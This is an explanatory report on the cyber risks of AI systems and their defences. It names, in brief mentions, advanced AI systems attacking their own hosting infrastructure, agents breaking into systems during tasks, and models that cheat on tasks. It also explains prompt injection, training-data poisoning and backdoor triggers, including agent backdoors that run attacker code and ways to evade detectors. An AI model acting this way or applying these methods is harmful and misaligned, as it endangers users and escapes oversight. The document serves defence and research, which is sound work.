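# Security-first AI development: the cyber risks of AI systems, the defences, and how to check vendors' claims

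## What security-first AI development means and what it protects

Security-first AI development means treating protection against attackers as a requirement from the first design decision. This requirement can delay or block a design, a training run or a release. The approach covers the data and code that go into a model, the finished model, and its testing, release and daily operation. No standard defines the phrase, so a company can use it without committing to anything specific.

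Security-first AI development grew out of ordinary computer security. It has become pressing because AI systems are valuable targets and now act on their users' behalf, and because attackers can use them against other computers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and concluded that organisations are adopting AI faster than they are preparing to secure it. Four of its authors disclose that they work for or helped found companies that sell AI security services. Their recommendations therefore call for more caution than this conclusion, which government agencies had already reached in 2023.

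### From secure by design to guidance for AI

The nearest established idea is secure by design, the software industry principle that makers should build in protection and ship safe settings so that customers don't have to add them. Software makers had long sold products, waited for someone to find the flaws and left customers to install the fixes at their own expense. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries urged them to change. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023) is based on three principles: makers take responsibility for how secure their customers end up, they are open about flaws, and senior executives lead the work. The agencies argued that a few root causes produce a large share of vulnerabilities, the flaws through which attackers get in. A maker who removes one cause, for example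 by switching to a programming language that rules out common memory errors, prevents a whole class of flaws.

Security-first development differs from secure by design in two ways. Secure by design mainly concerns the product that reaches customers, whereas an AI developer has things to protect before it has any customers, such as a half-trained model and the research behind it. Security-first development also gives the people responsible for security the authority to stop a release. CISA and its partners wanted makers to treat security as a "critical prerequisite to features and speed to market", but a company can review its code, ship safe settings and reward people who report flaws, and still release on the planned date whatever its testers find.

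That October, CISA (2023) extended the advice to makers of AI systems and models. The agency reasoned that AI is software and that AI engineers had neglected some routine precautions. *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* gives model files as one example. A file from an unknown source may carry code that runs when a program opens it, so the program needs protection against such code.

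Guidelines for AI alone followed in November 2023. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA published them with agencies from 16 other countries, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors. NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* make security a "core requirement" throughout a system's life, which they divide into four stages:

- Design. Staff learn the threats, and the team writes a threat model: an account of what it must protect, from whom, and by which routes an attack could come. It weighs security alongside performance when it decides whether to train a model, adapt one or buy access to one.
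- Development. The provider checks its suppliers, keeps track of its data, models and prompts, and records where each came from.
- Deployment. The provider protects the model and the computers it runs on, prepares for incidents, and releases only after security tests.
- Operation and maintenance. The provider monitors what goes into the system and what comes out, treats major updates like new versions, and shares what it learns.

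The advice applies to all types of AI systems, as CISA (2023) stressed, and not only to the most capable models.

In Europe it has since become a standard. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, builds on the 2023 guidelines and a British government code of practice, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the trade association techUK. The standard has 13 principles and adds a fifth phase, end of life, in which the owner of a retired model securely deletes its data and configuration. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standard. Most provisions use "shall", which marks a requirement. The standard still falls short of security-first development because it requires developers to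 test every model for security before release but doesn't specify a result that would block the release.

American work is less far along. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing "overlays", selections from its general catalogue of security controls fitted to particular uses of AI, such as assistants, predictive systems and agents (models that act through tools such as a browser or a mailbox). NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, gives 2027 as the completion date for all volumes. A second project, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI, reached a preliminary draft in December 2025. NIST held working sessions on it in April and May 2026 and is still reviewing comments, according to the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which a presidential order of 29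 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For the same reason, the overlays are now titled NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

The two leaders of CISA's Secure by Design campaign resigned in April 2025. About 300 firms had signed the campaign's pledge by then, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025), but CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* is voluntary and not legally binding. The agency's acting director responded that its approach would evolve but that it remained committed to the principles, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Secure by Design Initiative Leaders Resign*.

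### How developers make and serve a model

A developer of a large language model first gathers and cleans text, much of it from the public internet. During training, a program shows the model a passage, the model predicts what comes next, and the program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. After a vast number of repetitions, these numbers, called the model weights, contain everything the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model.

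The raw model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further, first on instructions paired with good responses and then on people's or other models' rankings of several answers. The developer then tests the model and packs its weights into files. A careful developer also signs the files cryptographically so that a recipient can check that nobody has changed them.

Some developers put a model's files on a public site for anyone to download. Others keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Either way, someone builds an application around the model. The application adds standing instructions (the system prompt), may fetch documents, and may let the model use tools. The developer can later use what users type as training material.

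*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into four layers (data, model, distribution and application) and 32 stages. It places a boundary wherever there is a change in who the possible attackers are or what they can reach. The first three layers make up most of the AI pipeline, which also includes the developer's computers, staff accounts and test environments.

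Security specialists sort possible damage under three headings. Confidentiality means only the right people can see something, integrity means nobody has tampered with it, and availability means it works when someone needs it. The table applies these headings to the four layers.

| Layer | Steal (confidentiality) | Alter (integrity) | Stop (availability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Private records, licensed text | Training examples, labels, records of where data came from | The storage that training reads from |
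| Model | Weights, training code, research results | Preference rankings, the weights themselves | The computers running a training job |
| Distribution | Weights in transit, signing keys | Model files, updates, third-party packages | The download site or update channel |
| Application | Customer data, system prompts, logs | Answers, and actions the model takes through tools | The service, through a flood of requests |

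Damage to one layer in the table spreads to the layers below it. If an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves (data poisoning), every copy of the model and every application built on it inherits the fault. Damage can also spread upward, because hostile messages that users send to an application may enter the next round of training. Batzolis and colleagues judge that application controls seldom repair a compromise that comes from the model layer.

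They also compared two governance frameworks and the EU's AI Act with their stages. Duties to document, log and report cluster around deployment, where outsiders can see the system, but the decisions with the largest consequences come earlier, when developers choose data and training methods. The comparison is based on texts and includes no measurements of attacks, but it explains why a developer who turns to security shortly before release has already made the most important choices.

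### Three kinds of cyber risk

Attacks on the pipeline target the data, code and systems used to build and run the product. An attacker may copy the model's weights, plant examples in the training data, or hide harmful code in a package that the developer gets from someone else (a supply-chain attack). Planted examples and harmful code can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

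Attacks on the deployed model come through its ordinary interface, and the attacker may be a paying customer with a valid account. In the best-known technique, prompt injection, a model follows text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or an email, as an instruction when it should only read it as data. Other attackers send thousands of queries to reconstruct the model's abilities or recover private training data. Passwords and locked server rooms do little to stop these attackers, who already have permission to use the system. Batzolis and colleagues therefore treat end users as a separate class, alongside outside attackers, insiders, and the intermediaries who run model-sharing sites or maintain software packages.

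The remaining kind is attacks carried out with or by the model. A criminal may use a model to find flaws in a hospital's software, or an agent may break into a system while doing a task that nobody meant as an attack. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) made this distinction early, separating techniques with an "effect on model" from those with an "effect on world". The NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction, with separate focus areas for securing AI systems, thwarting AI-enabled attacks and using AI for defence.

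The division matters because the losses fall on different people. Stolen weights hurt the developer, and a manipulated support assistant hurts the business that runs it, so both have a commercial reason to pay for protection. The hospital in the last example may have no dealings with the developer, so the developer has less reason of its own to prevent the harm. One attack can also fall into more than one category, as when a thief steals weights from the pipeline and then runs the model without the developer's safeguards to attack others.

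### Least privilege, layered defence and safe defaults

Three old rules of computer security recur in nearly all of this guidance. Least privilege means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs, so that a stolen account or a manipulated agent can do limited harm. Layered defence, or defence in depth, means arranging several protections so that the failure of one does not compromise the system (the wording is from *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief by the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum). The layers have to fail for different reasons, because two filters with the same blind spot will miss the same attacks. Safe defaults mean that a product is secure as delivered and that a customer has to act deliberately to weaken it. CISA compares them to seatbelts, which come with every new car at no extra charge.

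### Security and safety

Security concerns harm that an adversary causes on purpose, while AI safety concerns harm of any origin, including error. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose because it misread a question, that is a safety failure with no attacker involved. A thief copying the chatbot's billing records is a security failure, even if the medical advice is unaffected. CISA's 2023 guidance, however, uses "safety" for the protection of customers from malicious cyber activity, which most AI researchers would call security.

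AI safety depends on security because an attacker can undo safety work. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who corrupts the preference rankings can weaken that training, and someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to comply. The NCSC and its partners therefore describe cyber security as a necessary precondition for safety. Security alone doesn't make a model safe, because even a perfectly guarded model can give bad advice.

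Safety and security also overlap when the model itself is the attacker. Gekker and colleagues include cases in which an advanced system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it, and their experts ranked threat modelling for such "self-attacks" among the ten most cost-effective priorities. Safety researchers ordinarily deal with faults in a model's behaviour, but in these cases the fault also calls for security measures, namely restricted access, monitoring and isolation.

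### A threat model for a small firm

Suppose an online furniture shop with 30 staff builds a customer-support assistant using a large provider's model, which it pays to access through an API. The assistant answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds. The first version can read the whole order database and refund any order. Under the ETSI standard, the shop is both a developer, since it creates an AI system, and a system operator, since it runs one.

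The shop first lists its assets: customers' names, addresses and orders; the money that refunds can release; the credential (a secret key) that proves to the model provider that a request comes from the shop; and the service itself. The list omits the model's weights because the provider holds them, so RAND's security levels for weights, described in a later section, apply to the provider. The shop then lists possible attackers and the routes they could use. For each route, it estimates the likelihood of a successful attack in a year and what one success would cost, and multiplies the two. The figures below are invented.

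| Attacker and route | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's message tricks the assistant into showing other people's orders | 20% | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| A customer's message tricks it into paying refunds that the shop does not owe | 60% | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| An outsider finds the credential in published code and runs up charges | 15% | $40,000 | $6,000 |
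| An outsider slips harmful code into a package that the chat software uses | 3% | $200,000 | $6,000 |
| An employee copies the order database | 3% | $150,000 | $4,500 |
| An outsider floods the assistant with requests during a sale | 25% | $8,000 | $2,000 |

The first defence, which follows from the top row, is to remove the assistant's direct access to the order database. Ordinary software checks who has logged in and gives the assistant only that customer's orders, so someone who tricks the model can't get it to reveal any others. This is called least privilege, and it matches the ETSI provision that an AI system receive only the permissions it needs to function. If this defence cuts the chance from 20% to 2%, the expected loss falls from $30,000 to $3,000.

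The second defence, also outside the model, is a limit on refunds. The assistant may pay small amounts on its own, and a member of staff approves the rest. If that reduces the yearly damage from $20,000 to $3,000, the expected loss drops from $12,000 to $1,800. Together the two measures bring the total down from $60,500 to $23,300, and neither depends on the model detecting a trick. A line in the system prompt forbidding the assistant to discuss other people's orders would be cheaper, but a cleverly worded message could still extract the data.

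These estimates are uncertain, so the shop should check how much they could change without changing its decision. If the chance in the top row were 5% instead of 20%, refunds would rank first, but the same two defences would still lead. A smaller change matters in the package row. If the chance there were 6% instead of 3%, the row would equal the refund row, so the shop has good reason to find out which packages it uses and who maintains them.

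The ETSI standard lets operators take the cost of each defence into account. It also requires the shop to examine the model provider's security before relying on it, and to review the threat model when it adds a setting or option. Certificates help with the provider check only up to a point. If the shop later lets customers upload photographs of damaged furniture, it opens a new route for hidden instructions and needs to add a row to the threat model.

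### The objection from speed and openness

Critics object that security-first development takes money and time, and that developers who pause for security fall behind those who do not. CISA acknowledges in its 2023 guidance that development costs may rise, and the NCSC and its partners write that security requires "significant resources" throughout a system's life. *Secure-by-Design (and Demand)*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, doubts that suppliers will make this investment voluntarily, since profit is their primary motive.

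Defenders of security-first development reply that the comparison leaves out the cost of insecurity. CISA argues that early security work avoids expensive redesign and lowers the long-run cost of maintenance and fixes, but it doesn't put a figure on the saving. The newsletter adds the costs of regulatory penalties, recovery and lost customers. The reply is persuasive for cheap measures such as the furniture shop's refund limit, but weaker for protection against hostile states, which costs far more and gives much of its benefit to the public. Gekker and colleagues in effect accept this when they call for public investment in measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially.

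Developers who publish a model's weights let anyone study, adapt and run the model. They deliberately give up the confidentiality of the weights, and they cannot recall copies afterwards. ETSI acknowledges that some of its standard's provisions for developers apply less well to open-source models, and it did not design the standard for academics who build systems purely for research.

Security-minded developers answer that protection does not require general secrecy. A developer who gives weights away can still guard their integrity by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The hash does not stop someone from downloading an unaltered model and using it to attack others. In their guidance, the NCSC and its partners want providers to let outside researchers look for vulnerabilities and report them, which is more openness than companies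 might choose for themselves. But disclosure also carries risks. Batzolis and colleagues warn that a very detailed public inventory of a model's components can guide an attacker, and Ee and colleagues advised those who compile databases of attack techniques to consider restricting who may read them.

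## Keeping planted data out of training

Developers control training data less than any other part of the AI pipeline, because strangers write most of it. Training has two stages, pretraining on general text and fine-tuning on smaller, purpose-made datasets. The two stages use different sources, and different people could alter each source.

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, in which a program visits pages and saves what it finds. Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages, make up 97% of the documents available in the open training set Dolma 3, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Anyone who owns a website, edits Wikipedia or leaves a comment can add to this material. Licensed datasets come from a supplier, whose staff can alter them. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in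 *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a supplier may also, without notice, change how it cleans its data, and that a developer who kept no record of the earlier state will not see the difference.

Fine-tuning data comes from fewer sources. Contractors write sample answers and rank the model's answers. Batzolis and colleagues class a compromised contractor as an insider, with access that outsiders lack. Developers may also train on users' ratings and conversations. They also train models on text written by other models. A fault in the model that wrote the text can pass to the model trained on it, sometimes without a reader noticing anything wrong in the text.

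### How a planted document becomes a trigger

To poison training data through the open web, an attacker first gets text onto a page that a crawler will visit. The developer's software then strips the page down to plain text and discards pages that look like spam, are in the wrong language or read badly. If the planted text survives, the model learns to predict it like any other text. If every planted document contains an odd phrase followed by the behaviour the attacker wants, the model learns that the phrase predicts the behaviour, because the phrase occurs almost nowhere else and nothing in the rest of the data contradicts the link. The finished model then has a backdoor, with the phrase as its trigger.

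Planting data can be very cheap. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the pictures. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone can buy such a domain and put a different picture at the old address. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. An attacker could also use Wikipedia. Its volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but the official copies that developers download are made on a predictable schedule. An edit made just before a page is copied stays in the copy even after a volunteer repairs the live page. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

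Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text gets through the later steps. To avoid harming live sites, they inserted comments into saved copies of web pages, then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3. About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. A planted comment would therefore get through on about 0.13% of pages, or one in 750. An attacker who wanted 250 planted pages in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comment sections.

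Unlike a backdoor, poisoning that degrades a model generally will change its behaviour on ordinary prompts, so ordinary tests may find it. It can also require a large share of the data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports an experiment with 6,000 fine-tuning examples in which broad misbehaviour appeared only when between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad. Slanting a model's view of one topic takes a smaller share. Graf and colleagues shifted small models towards one company over a rival with planted text that made up 0.1% of the data or less. Instruction training then removed much of the slant, especially in larger models.

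### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to each training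 set and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

The researchers chose a harmless behaviour that was easy to measure. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A poisoned model should write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, which increases as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 was enough to indicate clearly degraded text. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not reliably poison any model.

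The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. If the same percentage had been necessary for the largest model, with its 260 billion training tokens, it would have taken 9.1 million planted tokens, or about 5,400 documents, but 250 were enough. The table extends the calculation to a hypothetical training set of 10 trillion tokens, far larger than any in the study.

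| Training tokens | Documents needed if the percentage matters | Documents needed if the count matters | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 250 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion | 5,400 | 250 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion (untested) | 208,000 | 250, if the pattern holds | 0.000004% |

Larger training sets favour the attacker, because the number of planted documents needed stays the same while a larger crawl offers more places to plant them. The fixed number also makes filtering harder. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents, a filter that removes 97% of them leaves 300, still more than the number that worked. The filter would have to remove 99% to leave only 100, the number that failed.

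The study's pretraining experiments covered only gibberish and a switch from English to German, so they did not show that 250 documents on the web can make a finished assistant do serious harm. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues did plant a harmful behaviour during fine-tuning, where a trigger made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with dangerous requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But that attacker needs access to the fine-tuning data, which is harder to get than access to the web. Anthropic also cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

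### Harmful backdoors and clean data

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a harmful backdoor planted during pretraining can survive into a finished agent. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The trigger was meant to make an agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker. When planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, the middle model on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. The success rate for a single attempt is lower. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

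At 0.1%, the planted text in this attack amounted to roughly 500,000 documents, far more than 250. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the success rate fell to 1.4% in a single training run. A lasting, harmful backdoor therefore seems to require many more planted documents than one that produces gibberish. However, the success rate rose with model size, the opposite of what Graf and colleagues found for slanted opinions. No one has tested either trend at the size of the leading models.

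Adding clean data may not dilute a poison either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer everything in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model fine-tuned only on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users. A new copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not produce this behaviour.

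Clarke and colleagues explain the result as a problem of telling two causes apart. In the planted examples the number task and the name always occur together, so training could link German to either, and it favours the task. Ordinary conversation contains no number task, so the German never appears. The clean examples contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

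L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where p is the number of planted examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 planted examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% is not evidence for the formula, but it does reproduce the general shape of their results.

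A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Clarke and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect with examples of a model cheating on tasks. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful answers under the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%. In their language experiments, they only fine-tuned two small models on data made for the purpose. In the German experiment, one of the two also learned the backdoor without clean data once it was trained on about 50,000 planted examples.

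### What each defence catches and misses

The first defence is to record where each item of training data came from, when the developer collected it and how software changed it afterwards. If a source turns out to be bad, the developer can use this record, called provenance, to find and remove everything that came from it, then retrain the model. The developer can also give more weight to sources with known authors. But a comment planted on a respectable news site will be recorded as coming from a respectable source. Batzolis and colleagues add that an attacker may falsify the records to disguise planted data.

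If a dataset's publisher issues a hash of each item, users can reject any item that has changed since it was collected. This check stops the attack through lapsed domains, and six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined adopted it. It also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized or compressed. A signed snapshot, a frozen copy of the dataset with a cryptographic signature, also shows who issued it. Neither measure helps if the planted item was already there when the publisher made the hash or the copy. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed copying articles in random order, or waiting long enough for volunteers to undo bad edits. A hash of a finished model cannot show what data went into it because, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, repeating a training run does not produce identical weights.

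Filters remove much of the planted text, but mainly because they remove much of any text. In Graf and colleagues' test, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because each planted comment was on an otherwise unique page. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed planted gibberish, so it might have stopped the original 250-document attack, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. Hu and colleagues' most effective planted text was also ordinary prose, with little for a filter to recognise.

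Screening for harmful content can also fail to show how much misbehaviour a dataset will cause. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two kinds of dataset that taught models the same false facts in different ways. One kind caused more misbehaviour, but the two did not visibly differ in harmful content. A detector picked up the falsehoods but did not indicate how much harm they would do. More generally, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misbehave.

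A developer can also limit how much it takes from any one source. If the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the data, the limit should be a number of documents, not a percentage. In a set of 260 billion tokens, a cap of 0.001% per website allows 2.6 million tokens from each site, six times as many as the 250 documents contained. Even a low cap does little against comments scattered over thousands of sites. A cap is more useful for contractors, since a few hundred examples from one person can be enough. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, about 500 planted examples among 100,000 clean ones created the backdoor. Mixing a doubtful source with similar clean data is not a safe substitute for leaving it out. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing marks that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, so that the marks cannot become triggers, but they have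 not tested this.

The last defence is to look for triggers in the finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on the tendency of poisoned models to repeat fragments of the data that poisoned them. The scanner collects these fragments and ranks those that change the model's behaviour in suspicious ways. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the behaviour. Microsoft tried it on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers who only have API access can't use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and Microsoft warns against treating it as a complete solution.

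Triggers based on meaning are harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. An attacker who knows the detection method can hide a trigger even better. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) examined only the weights of two small models and found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but in none of the 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for the method.

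Retraining a suspect model on good examples does not reliably fix it either. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had learned to misbehave from insecure code gave almost no bad answers on standard tests after retraining on 10,000 good examples. It still misbehaved on two of eight questions when the prompt resembled its original training data. Since a developer cannot guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to control what a deployed agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to issue a command, which separate software can block or send to a person for approval.

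## Checking the software and models taken from others

An AI project takes in much more from outside than training data. Its programmers install code packages, ready-made software that often installs further packages. They use build tools to turn source code into a finished product, and security scanners to check it for known flaws. They may download container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, and models that other people have trained. If the project includes agents, they add plug-ins that connect a model to outside tools. An attacker who gains control of any of these can often run code on the computers of everyone who uses it.

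LiteLLM's security notices (2026) describe two such cases from spring 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that gives programs a single way to send requests to more than 100 language models. In April, the company OX Security disclosed a flaw in Anthropic's toolkit for MCP, a common standard for agent plug-ins. Part of the toolkit ran any command it received, so LiteLLM, which used the toolkit, had to add its own protection. In May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, one of them from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and had never installed the package, and using fewer outside packages in this way is often the easiest protection.

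Developers discuss security problems far more often than official records suggest. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026; first released in December 2025) draws on 2.2 million discussions about AI projects from GitHub, where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, where they share models. A classifier picked out 312,868 that seemed to concern security, and only 320 of these were linked to an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The researchers read a sample of 753 closely and found 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. About 24% of the sample concerned the security of other people's packages, most often old versions with known flaws. Unsafe loading of files came up 85 times.

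Solutions were scarcer for models and data than for software. Problems with models and data came up 241 times in the sample, but the main fixes for them came up only 39 times. The totals include crashes caused by incompatible software, which were the largest group, so they do not measure attacks. The researchers removed about 13% of the discussions they checked by hand because these had nothing to do with security.

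### Model files that run code

A model file stores the weights and the structure that holds them. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, relies on pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and the loading program carries them out in order. One kind of instruction calls a named function. In a legitimate file, that function might set up a table of numbers. An attacker can instead name a function that runs a command on the computer as soon as someone loads the file, before anyone uses the model.

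Safer model formats leave out executable instructions. A SafeTensors file contains only the model's numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. For pickle files, PyTorch's `weights_only` setting blocks arbitrary code, and the toolkit Keras has a similar setting called `safe_mode`.

A safe format protects the computer that loads the model but doesn't make the model trustworthy. A backdoor learned from planted data is in the weights, so it survives conversion to SafeTensors. The format also doesn't help if a developer allows the model's publisher to supply code along with the weights. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, developers do this by setting `trust_remote_code` to true.

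Many developers use risky files despite public warnings. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models listed in a public database of unsafe models as of January 2026. The security firm Protect AI compiles the database by scanning the site. The database covers three threats: code that runs when the file loads, unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model, and changes to the model's structure that produce malicious answers to certain inputs.

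The researchers searched GitHub for the exact names of these models and found 3,757 of them (22%) in the code of 5,040 projects. Developers had also used 657 of the models in public apps on Hugging Face, and had fine-tuned 136 of them into 419 new models. Apart from test files, the most common flagged model was a sentiment classifier, which appeared in 449 projects and had 24 fine-tuned descendants. Only four of those descendants had moved to SafeTensors.

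A flag does not prove that anyone planted an attack. For example, the most often mentioned model on the list is a tiny test model from Hugging Face itself. The danger also depends on how a program loads the file, so the researchers looked for recurring patterns in the code around each model's name in 1,156 Python files from 817 projects. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin. The method finds only common patterns, so it could have missed a few careful projects, but such checks are evidently rare.

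They then looked at 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the flagged danger. In 553 of them, the program had no effective safeguard. Of the 533 that involved code running at load time, 272 used functions that offer no safeguard, and 261 left an available safeguard unset or switched it off. Some of the 261 may still have been protected, because an unset safeguard works if the installed version of the library applies it by default.

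### March 2026: a poisoned scanner

LiteLLM, a tool that forwards requests to many AI providers, suffered two supply-chain attacks in 2026. It is an attractive target because it needs keys for all of those providers. It is also present in 36% of cloud environments, according to *Three's a Crowd* (2026), an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz.

The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner maintained by the company Aqua Security. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used Aqua's credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of the Trivy add-on for GitHub's build service, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). A tag is a label that can be moved to different code, so a project that requested a particular version by its tag could still receive the attackers' code.

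LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its build process without fixing which version to use. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's two top executives, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), names two further weaknesses. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner had access to credentials that only other steps needed. These included the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which were long-lived. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI (the Python Package Index), the public site from which programmers install Python packages, also traces the attack to a credential exposed through Trivy.

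On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon after. Both versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to other computers, and sent them to the attackers. The malicious code in the first version ran when a program loaded LiteLLM. In the second, it also ran every time Python started, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, researchers at Endor Labs found the malicious code only in the packages and not in LiteLLM's public source code, so reviewing the source code would not have revealed it.

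The attack came to light because a bug in the attackers' code caused a crash, according to TechInformed, and a researcher at the company FutureSearch found the cause. The owner's account soon closed a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page as "not planned", and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion, as FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recorded at the time. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very probably taken over the account.

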